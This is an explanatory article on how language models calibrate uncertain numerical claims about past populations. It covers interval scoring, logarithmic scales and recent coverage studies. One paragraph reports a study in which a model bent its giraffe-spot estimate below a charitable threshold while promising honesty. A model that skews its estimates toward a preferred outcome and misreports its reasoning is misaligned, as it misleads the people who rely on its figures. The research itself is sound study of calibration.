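# Calibration of Language Models on Quantitative Claims About Historical Populations

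## How numbers about past populations are made

Historical demography is the study of how many people lived in past societies, and of their births, migrations and deaths. Historians need its figures to judge, for example, how productive an economy was or how deadly a famine was. Most of the figures are estimates, because few governments counted everyone before the nineteenth century and many of the older counts have been lost. Scholars work from the evidence that survives, and their estimates often differ, sometimes by a factor of three or more. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now give such figures on request. They are well calibrated if the confidence stated in their answers matches how often those answers are right.

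Published estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 to over 150 million, according to Hauser, Kondor and colleagues in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. Most estimates fall in the lower half of that range, and very few are near the top. Jongman, in *The Voice of the Silent Majority*, reports estimates of 60 to 100 million. The very high numbers go back to a calculation by Walter Scheidel, an ancient historian at Stanford. In *Roman population size* (2007), he wrote that the empire would have held up to 160 million people if all of it had been as crowded as one school of historians thinks Italy was. Scheidel did not believe that total. He offered it as an objection to the school, which at the time had published no total for the empire. A chatbot that answers "50 to 150 million" is therefore quoting a real range, but the upper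 end comes from this objection.

### Four kinds of evidence

Figures like these rest on full counts, partial registers, proxies and numbers in chronicles, and a single estimate often mixes several of them.

A full count tries to record every inhabitant. Scheidel cites a total of 12.2 million for peninsular Italy in 1881, and no rival school argues for a far higher one. But even a full count can miss people. If a register lists 14 million people and the undercount is 7 per cent, which Scheidel considers low, about another million went unrecorded. Older counts can be much less reliable. Early Chinese census totals fluctuate so wildly that some of the change must come from how officials did the counting. Rome held regular censuses in all its provinces from the time of Augustus, the first emperor, but almost none of the results survive.

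A partial register lists only the people an authority had some use for, such as taxpayers, soldiers or infants at baptism. To estimate the whole population, a historian has to multiply the count by a guess about everyone else. Rome's census of 28 BCE recorded 4,063,000 citizens. If that figure includes women and children, it is roughly the total number of citizens. If it includes only grown men, who make up about a third of a population with high mortality, the total is about three times as large. No surviving text states explicitly which is correct, and the figure excludes slaves either way. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a historian's blog series, reviews the rival readings and concludes that even a reliable and faithfully transmitted census leaves "ample ground for uncertainty and confusion", although its author thinks scholars have largely settled this case in favour of the lower numbers.

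A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a quantity nobody recorded. Archaeologists who walk the fields around Rome can map the traces of ancient farms, villas and villages, and the archaeologist Robert Witcher used such a map to estimate population by assuming how many people lived at each kind of site. His preferred assumptions give 710,000 inhabitants for the region around the capital, while his most generous ones give 1,398,000 from the same traces. Scheidel calculates that if the surveyors missed half the farms, the region held another 195,000 people. He regards the whole exercise as circular, since the answer depends on which starting assumptions a scholar finds appealing.

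Some numbers come directly from chronicles and other ancient writings, where the author may have had a motive to distort them or a copyist may have made a mistake. The Roman author Pliny reports a boast by the general Pompey that he had conquered 12,183,000 people in the East. Pompey had good reason to exaggerate and no obvious way to count them. Yet his figure may be about right, since it is close to an Ottoman census total of 12,045,791 for roughly the same lands in the 1870s and to a modern estimate of 12.5 million for Roman times. Copying errors can be hard to spot because a corrupted number looks as exact as a correct one. Two of the surviving Roman citizen tallies, 137,108 and 143,704, are so far below their neighbours that Scheidel suspects damage in copying, to which Latin numerals were especially prone.

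### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides the training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns what text is like in general, including which numbers tend to appear near which words. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce falsehoods. Neither stage gives the model a table of past populations with margins of error. Training on documents from the period would not provide one either. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that models built from old texts reflect the surviving archive, with its biases of literacy and genre, and do not simulate the population behind it.

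The simplest way for a model to produce a number is to recall a figure from its training text. How well this works depends a good deal on how much people have written about the subject. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of works behind them and some with fewer than fifty, and checked about 8,900 of the results. In their main analysis, of 16 models, model size and the volume of writing on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. The study did not test population figures, but models very likely recall them better for Rome than for a kingdom that few historians have studied. Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect errors on rarely mentioned facts. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern from which a model could work them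 out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A model can also recall a figure without its uncertainty. The clearest demonstration comes from chemistry, where *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the properties of molecules. One of its datasets assigns most measurements a default uncertainty of 0.6 kilocalories per mole, but one model's answers typically differed from the published values by only 0.020, a thirtieth of that. A prediction from a molecule's structure cannot match measurement noise that closely, so the researchers conclude that the model was retrieving the published values. The same could easily happen with historical populations. The historian Bruce Frier estimates that the Roman Empire had 61.4 million people in 164 CE, a figure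 that rests partly on a schematic growth rate given in a footnote. A model could easily repeat the ".4" without mentioning that growth rate.

Where sources disagree, a model usually gives only one side. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions to which web pages give incompatible answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions and only one for nearly all the others. The more one account outnumbered its rival in a public sample of web text, the more often models gave only one. The sample was a substitute for the models' training data, which developers mostly do not disclose, and the questions were not specifically about populations. If the same pattern holds for population figures, a person who asks about Rome will tend to get the much-repeated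 figure, whether or not it is well supported.

A model can also work out a number in written steps before it answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the prompt mentioned that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was at or below 40 million. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 multiplied 450 spots by 120,000 giraffes and got 54 million. It then lowered the spots per giraffe to 400, 350 and finally 300, while hardly changing the number of giraffes, and reached 36 million. It repeatedly promised an honest answer in its written steps. Across many runs, most models' estimates leaned at least somewhat towards whichever side of the threshold helped the good cause.

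Historians can estimate a city's population by multiplying its area by an assumed population density. The usual figure for the city of Rome is one million people. In an article reprinted by Brewminate as *Vox Populi*, the archaeologist Glenn Storey points out that this implies 72,150 people per square kilometre, about as dense as parts of modern Hong Kong. Storey instead uses a density from house-by-house counts at Pompeii and Ostia, and arrives at about half a million. The area is easier to establish than the density, so both estimates depend almost entirely on the density chosen.

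Recall and reasoning are not fully separate. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning first helps models even when a question only requires recalling a fact, partly because the related facts they write down lead them to the answer. When a model invents those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Finally, a chatbot with a search tool can look a number up. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests answering from memory and answering with search separately. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 per cent from memory and 73.2 per cent with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 and 83.8 per cent. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps do not measure how much search helps. Every question in the memory test has a single answer that Wikipedia supports, unlike the question of how many people lived in the Roman Empire.

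Search does not resolve the disagreement either. A model may find Jongman's range of 60 to 100 million, or Hauser and colleagues' range of 50 to over 150 million. If it reads only one page, the user gets only that page's range.

### Saying how sure one is

In 1886 the German historian Karl Julius Beloch gave a point estimate, a single number, of 54 million for the Roman Empire's population in 14 CE. The University of St Andrews' *How should historians represent mathematically what we know about the population* (2018), a blog post about this figure, warns that unwary readers mistake such numbers for precise knowledge. Beloch later raised his estimate to 70 or 80 million.

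An interval consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and a stated probability that the true value lies between them. Scheidel's proposed population peak of 59 to 72 million looks like an interval but has no stated probability. According to the St Andrews post, he probably did not mean to rule out 58 million, but the range does not show how unlikely he thought it was. The post proposes that historians spread their belief over all the possible values, so they would have to state how improbable 40 million or 100 million would be. That would also help anyone who multiplies the population by another uncertain number, such as consumption per head, and needs to know how uncertain the product is.

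Intervals with stated probabilities can be checked in bulk. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 out of 100 of its 90 per cent intervals contain the true value. If clearly fewer do, because the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, the model is overconfident. The check requires an answer key, a set of values to mark the answers against. A key is easy to find for the population of Italy in 1881. The population of the Roman Empire, however, is a contested quantity, meaning that competent scholars publish incompatible estimates of it, so whoever marks the answers must first decide what counts as right.

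A model may also fail to express its uncertainty in its answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) uses "calibration" for a property of a model's internal probabilities, and notes that users do not automatically see these. A model could assign sensible probabilities to every value between 40 and 100 million and still answer only "54 million". Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests encourage this. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never lowers the score, and a specific date scores better than "sometime in autumn".

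### Three different faults

The simplest fault is a wrong number, such as 5 million for the whole Roman Empire. Better sources or better recall would fix it.

Overconfidence is harder to catch when the number is right. "The Roman Empire had 65 million inhabitants at its peak" may well be true, but nobody knows enough to state it without qualification, and a reader who sees only that sentence has no reason to expect that the next book will give 90 million. The claim would get full credit on a test that grades only the number, so a model can score very well and still be overconfident.

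A model can also express too much doubt about a well-documented number. Suppose it answers the question about peninsular Italy in 1881 by explaining that historical populations are uncertain and that historians disagree. It avoids error but withholds a figure that anyone can look up. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would fail at modelling language. Blanket caution is therefore a poor way to correct overconfidence. If a model attaches the same warnings to every historical figure, readers cannot tell that the warnings are justified for Rome but misleading for nineteenth-century Italy.

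## What calibration means for a numerical estimate

Suppose three models each give a 90 per cent interval for the peak population of the Roman Empire. Model A's interval is 50 to 55 million, B's is 40 to 80 million and C's is 5 to 200 million. C's interval is the most likely to contain the true number and the least useful to a reader. Statisticians have developed ways to weigh these two qualities against each other, mostly for forecasts of weather and epidemics. Their methods also work for estimates about the past. The serious difficulty is that nobody can now count the Roman population to check an estimate, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained.

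### Coverage and sharpness

Take a set of N questions. For each one, write l for the lower bound of the model's interval, u for the upper bound and y for the true value. Then

coverage = (number of questions for which l ≤ y ≤ u) ÷ N

average width = (sum of u − l over all the questions) ÷ N

A model that states 90 per cent each time must have a coverage of about 0.9 to be calibrated. The usual measure of sharpness is the average width of the intervals, with narrower intervals being sharper. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, while calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. Measuring the sharpness of a model's answers about Rome therefore requires only the answers, but measuring their coverage also requires true values.

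High coverage is easy to get, so coverage alone is a poor test of a model's estimates. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of how well language models forecast numbers in the news, note that a model has perfect coverage if its intervals are always infinitely wide. For a population, "between zero and infinity" is enough. This gives 100 per cent coverage, which is too high for 90 per cent intervals, but a model could get exactly 90 per cent by answering "zero to infinity" to nine questions in ten and, wrongly, "exactly one person" to the tenth. Sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are, is also a poor test alone, because a model can give a single number with no width, however wrong it is.

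Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. They simulated 10,000 forecasts by several imaginary forecasters. One knew the current state of the simulated weather, and another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Their 90 per cent intervals covered 90.0 and 90.7 per cent of the outcomes respectively, but the first forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the second's. A model that gave the same range for every ancient city, wide enough to include the populations of nine-tenths of them, would likewise be calibrated, but readers would learn nothing about a particular city from it.

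Coverage and average width can mislead even when considered together. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) compares methods for making 95 per cent intervals on a simulated series whose uncertainty changed from step to step. One method had almost exactly the right coverage and the smallest average width, 3.79 compared with 4.00 for intervals taken from the true distribution, but its intervals collapsed to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. The historical equivalent would be a model that gives sensible ranges for most populations and a single number with no range for the hardest cases. Detecting this problem requires scoring each interval separately and averaging the scores.

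### The Winkler interval score

The standard score for one interval goes back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and usually bears Winkler's name:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

The first term is the width of the interval. The symbol α stands for the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.1 for a 90 per cent interval. The distance d is the gap between the true value and the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the value lies inside. Lower scores are better. For a 90 per cent interval, 2/α is 20, so missing by one million adds as much to the score as 20 million of extra width. For a 99 per cent interval, the multiplier is 200, so the same miss adds ten times as much.

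The score is proper, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Suppose a model raises its upper bound by one small step. The extra width adds one step to the score, but if the truth lies above the bound, the penalty falls by 20 steps. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score as long as the probability of a higher truth exceeds 5 per cent, so the best upper bound leaves exactly 5 per cent of the probability above it. By the same argument, the best lower bound leaves 5 per cent below it. These are the bounds of the 90 per cent interval that matches the model's own probabilities, so it cannot improve its expected score by reporting a wider or narrower one.

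The score therefore suits an interval with equal tails. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that no score suits the shortest interval that holds 90 per cent of the probability, at least for the kinds of belief that matter in practice. The two intervals differ when belief is lopsided, as it may well be for Rome, where a few very high totals are possible but unlikely. A test should therefore ask the model for an interval with a 5 per cent chance that the true figure lies below it and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above.

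An improper score can look reasonable and still reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, whose original spread was too narrow, and looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best average score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, which widened the forecasts. Under two improper scores it was 0.05 and 0.02, which made the forecasts nearly certain. One of these improper scores is just the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Training a model on such a score would make it overconfident.

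### Why historical quantities call for logarithms

Historians often know a population only to within a multiplicative factor. They might put an empire at 40 to 80 million people and a town at 4,000 to 8,000. Both ranges are equally vague in relative terms, since each upper bound is twice the lower. In absolute terms, however, the first interval is 40 million wide and the second is 4,000 wide, so the town would barely affect the average width over both questions.

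Logarithms remove this problem because they turn ratios into differences:

log interval score = ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln k

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the factor by which the truth lies outside the interval. k equals y/u if the truth is above the interval, l/y if it is below, and 1 if it is inside, which makes the penalty zero. The intervals for the empire and the town now both have a width of ln 2, or 0.69. Qin and Andriushchenko average this score over all their questions.

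Logarithms also treat overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. If the truth is 60 million, guesses of 30 million and 120 million are each wrong by a factor of two, but the absolute error of the second is twice as large. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the difference between the logarithms of the guess and the truth approximates a percentage error relative to their average. The approximation holds quite well even when the guess and the truth differ by a factor of two or three, which is about the range of many historical disputes.

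The score stays proper because a logarithm preserves order. If a model gives a 5 per cent chance to a population above 80 million, it gives the same chance to the population's logarithm being above ln 80 million, so the argument about moving the bounds still applies. Gneiting and Raftery prove this for any transformation that never decreases. But the logarithms have to be taken before scoring. Bosse and colleagues warn that taking logarithms of the scores themselves makes them improper, and in their simulated example, doing so made overconfident models score best.

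The choice of scale can change which of two intervals is sharper. If the true population is 60 million, the intervals 10 to 60 million and 60 to 115 million both contain it. The first is narrower by 5 million people, but the second is much sharper on a logarithmic scale because its bounds differ by a factor of less than two, compared with six for the first. The logarithmic scale seems more sensible for most population questions, though someone planning grain shipments may still care about absolute numbers.

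Zero has no logarithm, so an interval that starts at zero gets an infinitely bad score, however low its upper bound. Few population questions have this problem, but a death toll can be zero. Bosse and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant to every number before taking logarithms. The choice of constant affects the scores of small quantities but hardly matters for quantities more than fifty times as large as the constant.

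Some tests express answers as powers of ten. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) test language models on *FermiEval*, a set of rough-estimation questions. The answer to how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, for example, is 13, meaning 10 to the power of 13. An interval of 12 to 14 spans a factor of 100. Scores in powers of ten are smaller than those in natural logarithms by a constant factor of about 2.3, so the ranking of the answers stays the same.

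### Scoring the three answers about Rome

A's interval of 50 to 55 million has a logarithmic width of ln(55/50), or 0.095. If the true population was 60 million, it exceeds A's upper bound by a factor of 60/55, whose logarithm is 0.087. Multiplying that by 20 gives a penalty of 1.74, and adding the width gives a total of about 1.84. The same arithmetic gives the other scores.

| 90% interval, in millions | Score if the truth is 52 | Score if the truth is 60 | Score if the truth is 100 |
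|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 to 55 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 12.05 |
| B: 40 to 80 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5.16 |
| C: 5 to 200 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.69 |

Each answer scores best for one of these true populations. A beats B for any population between about 48.5 and 56.7 million. Above that, B leads until about 93 million, where C overtakes it. Published estimates of the empire's peak fall on both sides of 93 million, so historians cannot say for certain which of the three models did best. They can still say that C's answer is safer but much less informative, and that A's answer is slightly narrower but carries a large risk. At 60 million, B's score is about 1.1 better than A's, while at 52 million, A's is only about 0.6 better than B's.

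A good score also doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. Suppose that, over many questions, one model always gives an upper bound twice the lower, like B, and another always gives one forty times the lower, like C. The second model's intervals always contain the true value. The first model could miss by 25 per cent on two questions out of three and still have a slightly better average score, although its coverage would be 33 per cent instead of the stated 90. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, makes a similar point with coins. If an expert gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses, the familiar proper scores are the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails. An assessment of calibration should therefore include coverage as well as the score.

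### Scoring a whole distribution

An interval doesn't show how a model distributes probability between the bounds. The University of St Andrews post on Beloch's estimate proposed that historians state a probability for every possible value, and language models can do this too. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had models choose a bell curve or another standard distribution to express their estimates of statistics on health, pay and company finance.

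The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares such a distribution with the true value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability the model gives to the true value being x or less. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the true value y and 1 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared gap between the two over all possible values of x. Suppose a model puts half its probability on 50 million and half on 70 million, and the truth is 60 million. Between 50 and 70 million, F is one half, and the other term changes from 0 to 1 at 60 million. The squared gap is therefore one quarter across that 20 million range, and the score is 5 million. A point estimate of 54 million would score 6 million, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error.

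The CRPS is proper because a model minimises its expected penalty at every threshold by reporting the probability it really holds. Suppose the model gives probability q to a population of 60 million or less but reports p. Its expected penalty at that threshold is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The same holds at every other threshold, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting its true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the CRPS is also strictly proper, meaning that any other report has a worse expected score. The interval score is less demanding, since it depends only on the two bounds. For populations, one would replace x and y by their logarithms, and the point estimate of 54 million would then score about 0.105, roughly a 10 per cent error.

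A practical compromise between one interval and a full distribution is to ask for a median and several intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes scoring these with a weighted average of the median's error and the interval scores at several levels. With enough levels, this average approximates the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams, asked for a median and 11 intervals.

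### Accuracy, consistency and caution

Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the truth. An accurate model can still be overconfident, while a model whose estimates are typically off by a factor of two can be calibrated, as long as its 90 per cent intervals contain the truth nine times in ten. Renda and colleagues measure the two qualities separately, using the average error of the central estimate for accuracy and the CRPS for calibration. The CRPS is a little awkward for this purpose because it also gets worse when a calibrated forecast is wide, so a poor CRPS may reflect large but correctly stated uncertainty.

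Consistency means giving the same answer when someone asks again. A model that replies "61.4 million" twenty times may be recalling the same book each time. Variation between answers can be more informative. Epstein and colleagues propose that each interval a model gives reflects only part of the model's distribution, and that the part differs from query to query. If so, each interval would be too narrow, but one could recover the missing tails by asking repeatedly and combining low values of the lower bounds with high values of the upper bounds. Even if this hypothesis about model behavior is correct, the method would not correct a mistake shared by all the answers, because the recovered distribution would still be the model's own, and the model may have learned the wrong figure.

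Being cautious means preferring intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes "conservative" validity, where coverage is at least the stated level, from exact validity, where it equals that level, and observes that many applications can tolerate moderate over-coverage. Overly wide intervals may be reasonable for an engineer designing a flood barrier, but they are less useful to a historian comparing two empires, because sufficiently wide ranges overlap for almost any pair. A model whose 90 per cent intervals contain the true value every time over a long run of questions is underconfident rather than calibrated.

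### Why a single answer cannot be calibrated

B's interval for the Roman Empire either contains the true number or does not, so its coverage is either 100 per cent or zero and cannot match the stated 90 per cent. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines calibration for a finite set of predictions as requiring the stated probabilities to add up to the number of events that occur. For ten 90 per cent intervals, the probabilities add up to nine, so nine of the intervals should contain the true number. Calibration does not determine which interval misses, so it could be the one for the Roman Empire.

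This definition can apply to past events. Höltgen requires only that the outcome is not available to whoever makes the prediction. That condition is easy to meet for the population of the Roman Empire but surprisingly hard for well-documented populations. The Italian census of 1881, for example, may be in a model's training data, in which case a narrow, correct interval shows good recall but little about how the model handles uncertainty.

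The set of questions also has to be fairly large. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 12 per cent chance of covering all 20 true values, if its errors are independent. With 100 questions, its coverage will typically vary by about three percentage points either way. Errors on historical questions are often far from independent. If the higher reading of Rome's census of 28 BCE were correct, intervals for Italy, the city of Rome and the whole empire could all miss the true values, and the three questions would provide little more information than one.

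A harder problem is deciding which set of questions an answer belongs to. Suppose three-quarters of the questions in a test concern modern censuses, where a model's coverage is 98 per cent, and the rest concern antiquity, where it is 66 per cent. Overall coverage is 90 per cent, but a reader who relies on that figure for an ancient empire will trust the model's estimate too much. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the set the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) explains that a single case can be classified in many ways, each of which may suggest a different probability. The same paper mentions "multicalibration", a stricter standard that requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups. Applied to this example, it would reveal the model's low coverage on antiquity, provided that antiquity was one of the subgroups.

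Making the comparison group more specific does not give the probability for a single case. *On Individual Risk* (2014) considers the chance that a man named Sam will die within a year. Each added detail about Sam, such as his age or whether he smokes, shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left. The same happens quickly with the Roman Empire, because few ancient empires were of comparable size. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point that data can reveal average outcomes in a large enough group, but not the probability for one individual.

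A 90 per cent interval for Rome still has meaning. *On Individual Risk* judges forecasts against what happened and needs no "true probability" behind each event. The empire had some definite number of inhabitants, and the 90 per cent describes how well the evidence determines that number. Readers can give the figure some weight if the same model has proved calibrated on similar questions whose answers are known. This assumes that those questions resemble the one about Rome, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Populations with a reliable count are those with good surviving records, while Rome's total is disputed because most of its records are lost.

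## How often models' ranges contain the true number

Between October 2025 and April 2026, four research groups asked language models for ranges or probability distributions for numbers whose true values were known. None asked about ancient populations, but their results are the closest available evidence of how reliable a model's range for Rome's population would be.

### Four experiments

In *FermiEval*, Epstein and colleagues tested models on 500 rough-estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. Each model had to give whole-number powers of ten as the lower and upper bounds of its range. The main models were small commercial ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of xAI's Grok. On average, their 99 per cent intervals contained the true answer only about 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini's coverage hardly depended on the confidence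 level in the prompt. It was 63 per cent when the prompt specified 90 per cent confidence, 59 per cent at 95 and 64 per cent at 99. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key, which itself consists of estimates. For example, one question asks for the total weight of the ants on Earth, which has only been estimated.

To test models on numbers they were unlikely to have memorised, Renda and colleagues calculated 178 averages for random subgroups in three large datasets on health, salaries and company finance. One example is the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The models' distributions were about as informative as an estimate from five records drawn at random from the subgroup, such as five patients. The central estimates of OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the truth than the five-record estimates for 74 per cent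 of the health statistics, 51 per cent of the finance statistics and 37 per cent of the salary statistics. When the comparison used 30 records, the share fell to 38 per cent for health and 9 per cent for salaries. The models' distributions were too narrow for health and finance but too wide for salaries, the only clear case of underconfidence in the four experiments.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) has the questions closest to historical demography. It tested eleven models on 400 questions about population statistics, with 100 from each of four sources: an international personality survey, an American health survey, a collection of national health statistics and a set of job data. One question asks what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. For each question, the models gave a point estimate and a 95 per cent interval.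 The intervals contained the true number 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Many intervals were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. On percentages from the American health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0 per cent, while the true median was 40.3 per cent.

Qin and Andriushchenko used 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question was how many deaths from an Air India crash would be confirmed by October 2025 (the answer was 260). Eleven models could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90 per cent interval. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, with 79.1 per cent of its intervals containing the answer, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5 per cent. Models did worst on large numbers. When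 the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' coverage was above 80 per cent. When it was above 100,000, as the population of almost any ancient state would be, most were below 65 per cent and several were below 50.

The last two experiments both included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95 per cent intervals covered about 43 per cent of Hobor and colleagues' statistics, while its 90 per cent intervals covered 65 to 73 per cent of the news outcomes when the prompt included some background. A model's coverage can therefore differ by more than 20 points depending on the questions, so a single coverage figure for "language models" would mean very little.

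### Model size, reasoning effort and web search

Larger models generally do better. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true number 42.6 per cent of the time, against 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 had a smaller lead within its own family, at 20.0 against 14.8 per cent. Renda and colleagues also found larger models better calibrated on the whole, though the ranking changed from subject to subject. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, newer models did better than older ones from the same company, but sometimes only slightly. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true number 75.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1's 74.6 per cent, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score because its ranges were narrower.

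Experiments have given mixed results on whether coverage depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes out before it answers. Hobor and colleagues compared low, medium and high effort and found that the intervals became wider relative to the estimates, but coverage did not change significantly across the models as a group. Renda and colleagues also found that effort made no meaningful difference. On news forecasts, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65 per cent at low effort to 73 per cent at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, which may be chance, and GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

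A likely reason for the disagreement is that the forecasting prompts in this comparison included background information that the models could reason from. A model that has never learned how common a health condition is can't work it out by writing more. If that is right, extra reasoning should help with a historical population when the model has learned some relevant evidence, such as a city's area or a tax register, and do little for a kingdom about which it has learned almost nothing.

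A search tool improved the news forecasts, most of all for the weaker models, but web search made answers worse overall when Hobor and colleagues tried it on 25 questions from each of their four datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77 per cent. Only GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the group without search, seemed to improve, and that may have been chance. The trial was small and measured the error of the point estimate rather than coverage.

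Much of the difference is probably due to what a search can find. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that do not appear word for word in any publication, so a search is likely to return a similar figure for a different group of people. In *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), every model improved by a wide margin when given the Wikipedia page behind a question. Historical populations fall between these two cases, because the web has many pages with published estimates of Rome's population but none with the true number.

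The wording of the request also affects coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75 to 68 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74 to 67. People rarely specify a level when they ask a chatbot about the past, so they should expect narrower ranges.

### Results since April 2026

Later results are similar. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, had twelve models estimate the size of causal effects. Of 2,231 usable intervals with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, 39 per cent contained the true value.

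Models do better when they state their confidence in a single answer instead of giving a range. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the news forecasts, these two models' 90 per cent intervals fell 16 and 11 points short of 90 per cent coverage. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but choosing the width of a range may be harder for a model than judging whether an answer is right. Effort made no visible difference in *ConfidenceBench* either, where GPT-5's gap was 8 points at low effort, 7 at the standard setting and 8 at high.

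As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an interval test of the models released in the second half of the year. If the trend in Qin and Andriushchenko's results has continued, those models are somewhat better calibrated than the ones described here.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" that would explain the flat coverage they found. On this hypothesis, the model uses only a randomly placed slice of its distribution in each query, which holds a share β of the total probability. It then reports an interval as if the slice were the whole distribution.

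The consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose the slice begins at percentile I of the full distribution, written as a fraction. For an interval that leaves out probability α, the reported bounds lie at these percentiles:

lower bound = I + βα/2

upper bound = I + β(1 − α/2)

The interval therefore holds β(1 − α) of the full distribution. If that distribution is calibrated, coverage will be β(1 − α) instead of the stated 1 − α. As the stated confidence approaches 100 per cent, coverage approaches β. The table compares the prediction for β = 0.65 with GPT-4o mini's results. The last column gives results for intervals the researchers built from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible whole-number answer, instead of its stated ranges.

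| Stated confidence | Coverage predicted by the tunnel (β = 0.65) | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% | 90% |

The last column is the best evidence for the tunnel hypothesis, because it shows that the model's own probabilities were spread more widely than the ranges it wrote down. At the 99 per cent level, though, even the wider ranges contained the true number 9 points less often than they should have, so the underlying distribution was also too narrow or in the wrong place.

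The stated ranges are weaker evidence for the tunnel account. With 500 questions, chance can easily move a coverage figure by two points, so the fit is tolerable. But the account predicts a rise of about six points between the 90 and 99 per cent levels, and the actual rise was one. A simpler explanation fits at least as well: the model writes much the same range whatever confidence level it is asked for. The answer format may have contributed, since a model that had to answer in whole powers of ten could widen its range only by a factor of ten at a time.

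Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasts had no such restriction. They tested three models at 80, 90 and 95 per cent. The intervals widened, but coverage fell further below the stated level at each step. The tunnel explanation also predicts a growing shortfall, of 16, 18 and 19 percentage points if β = 0.8. However, many other explanations predict the same pattern, and because β can differ for every model and question, some value of it would fit almost any shortfall.

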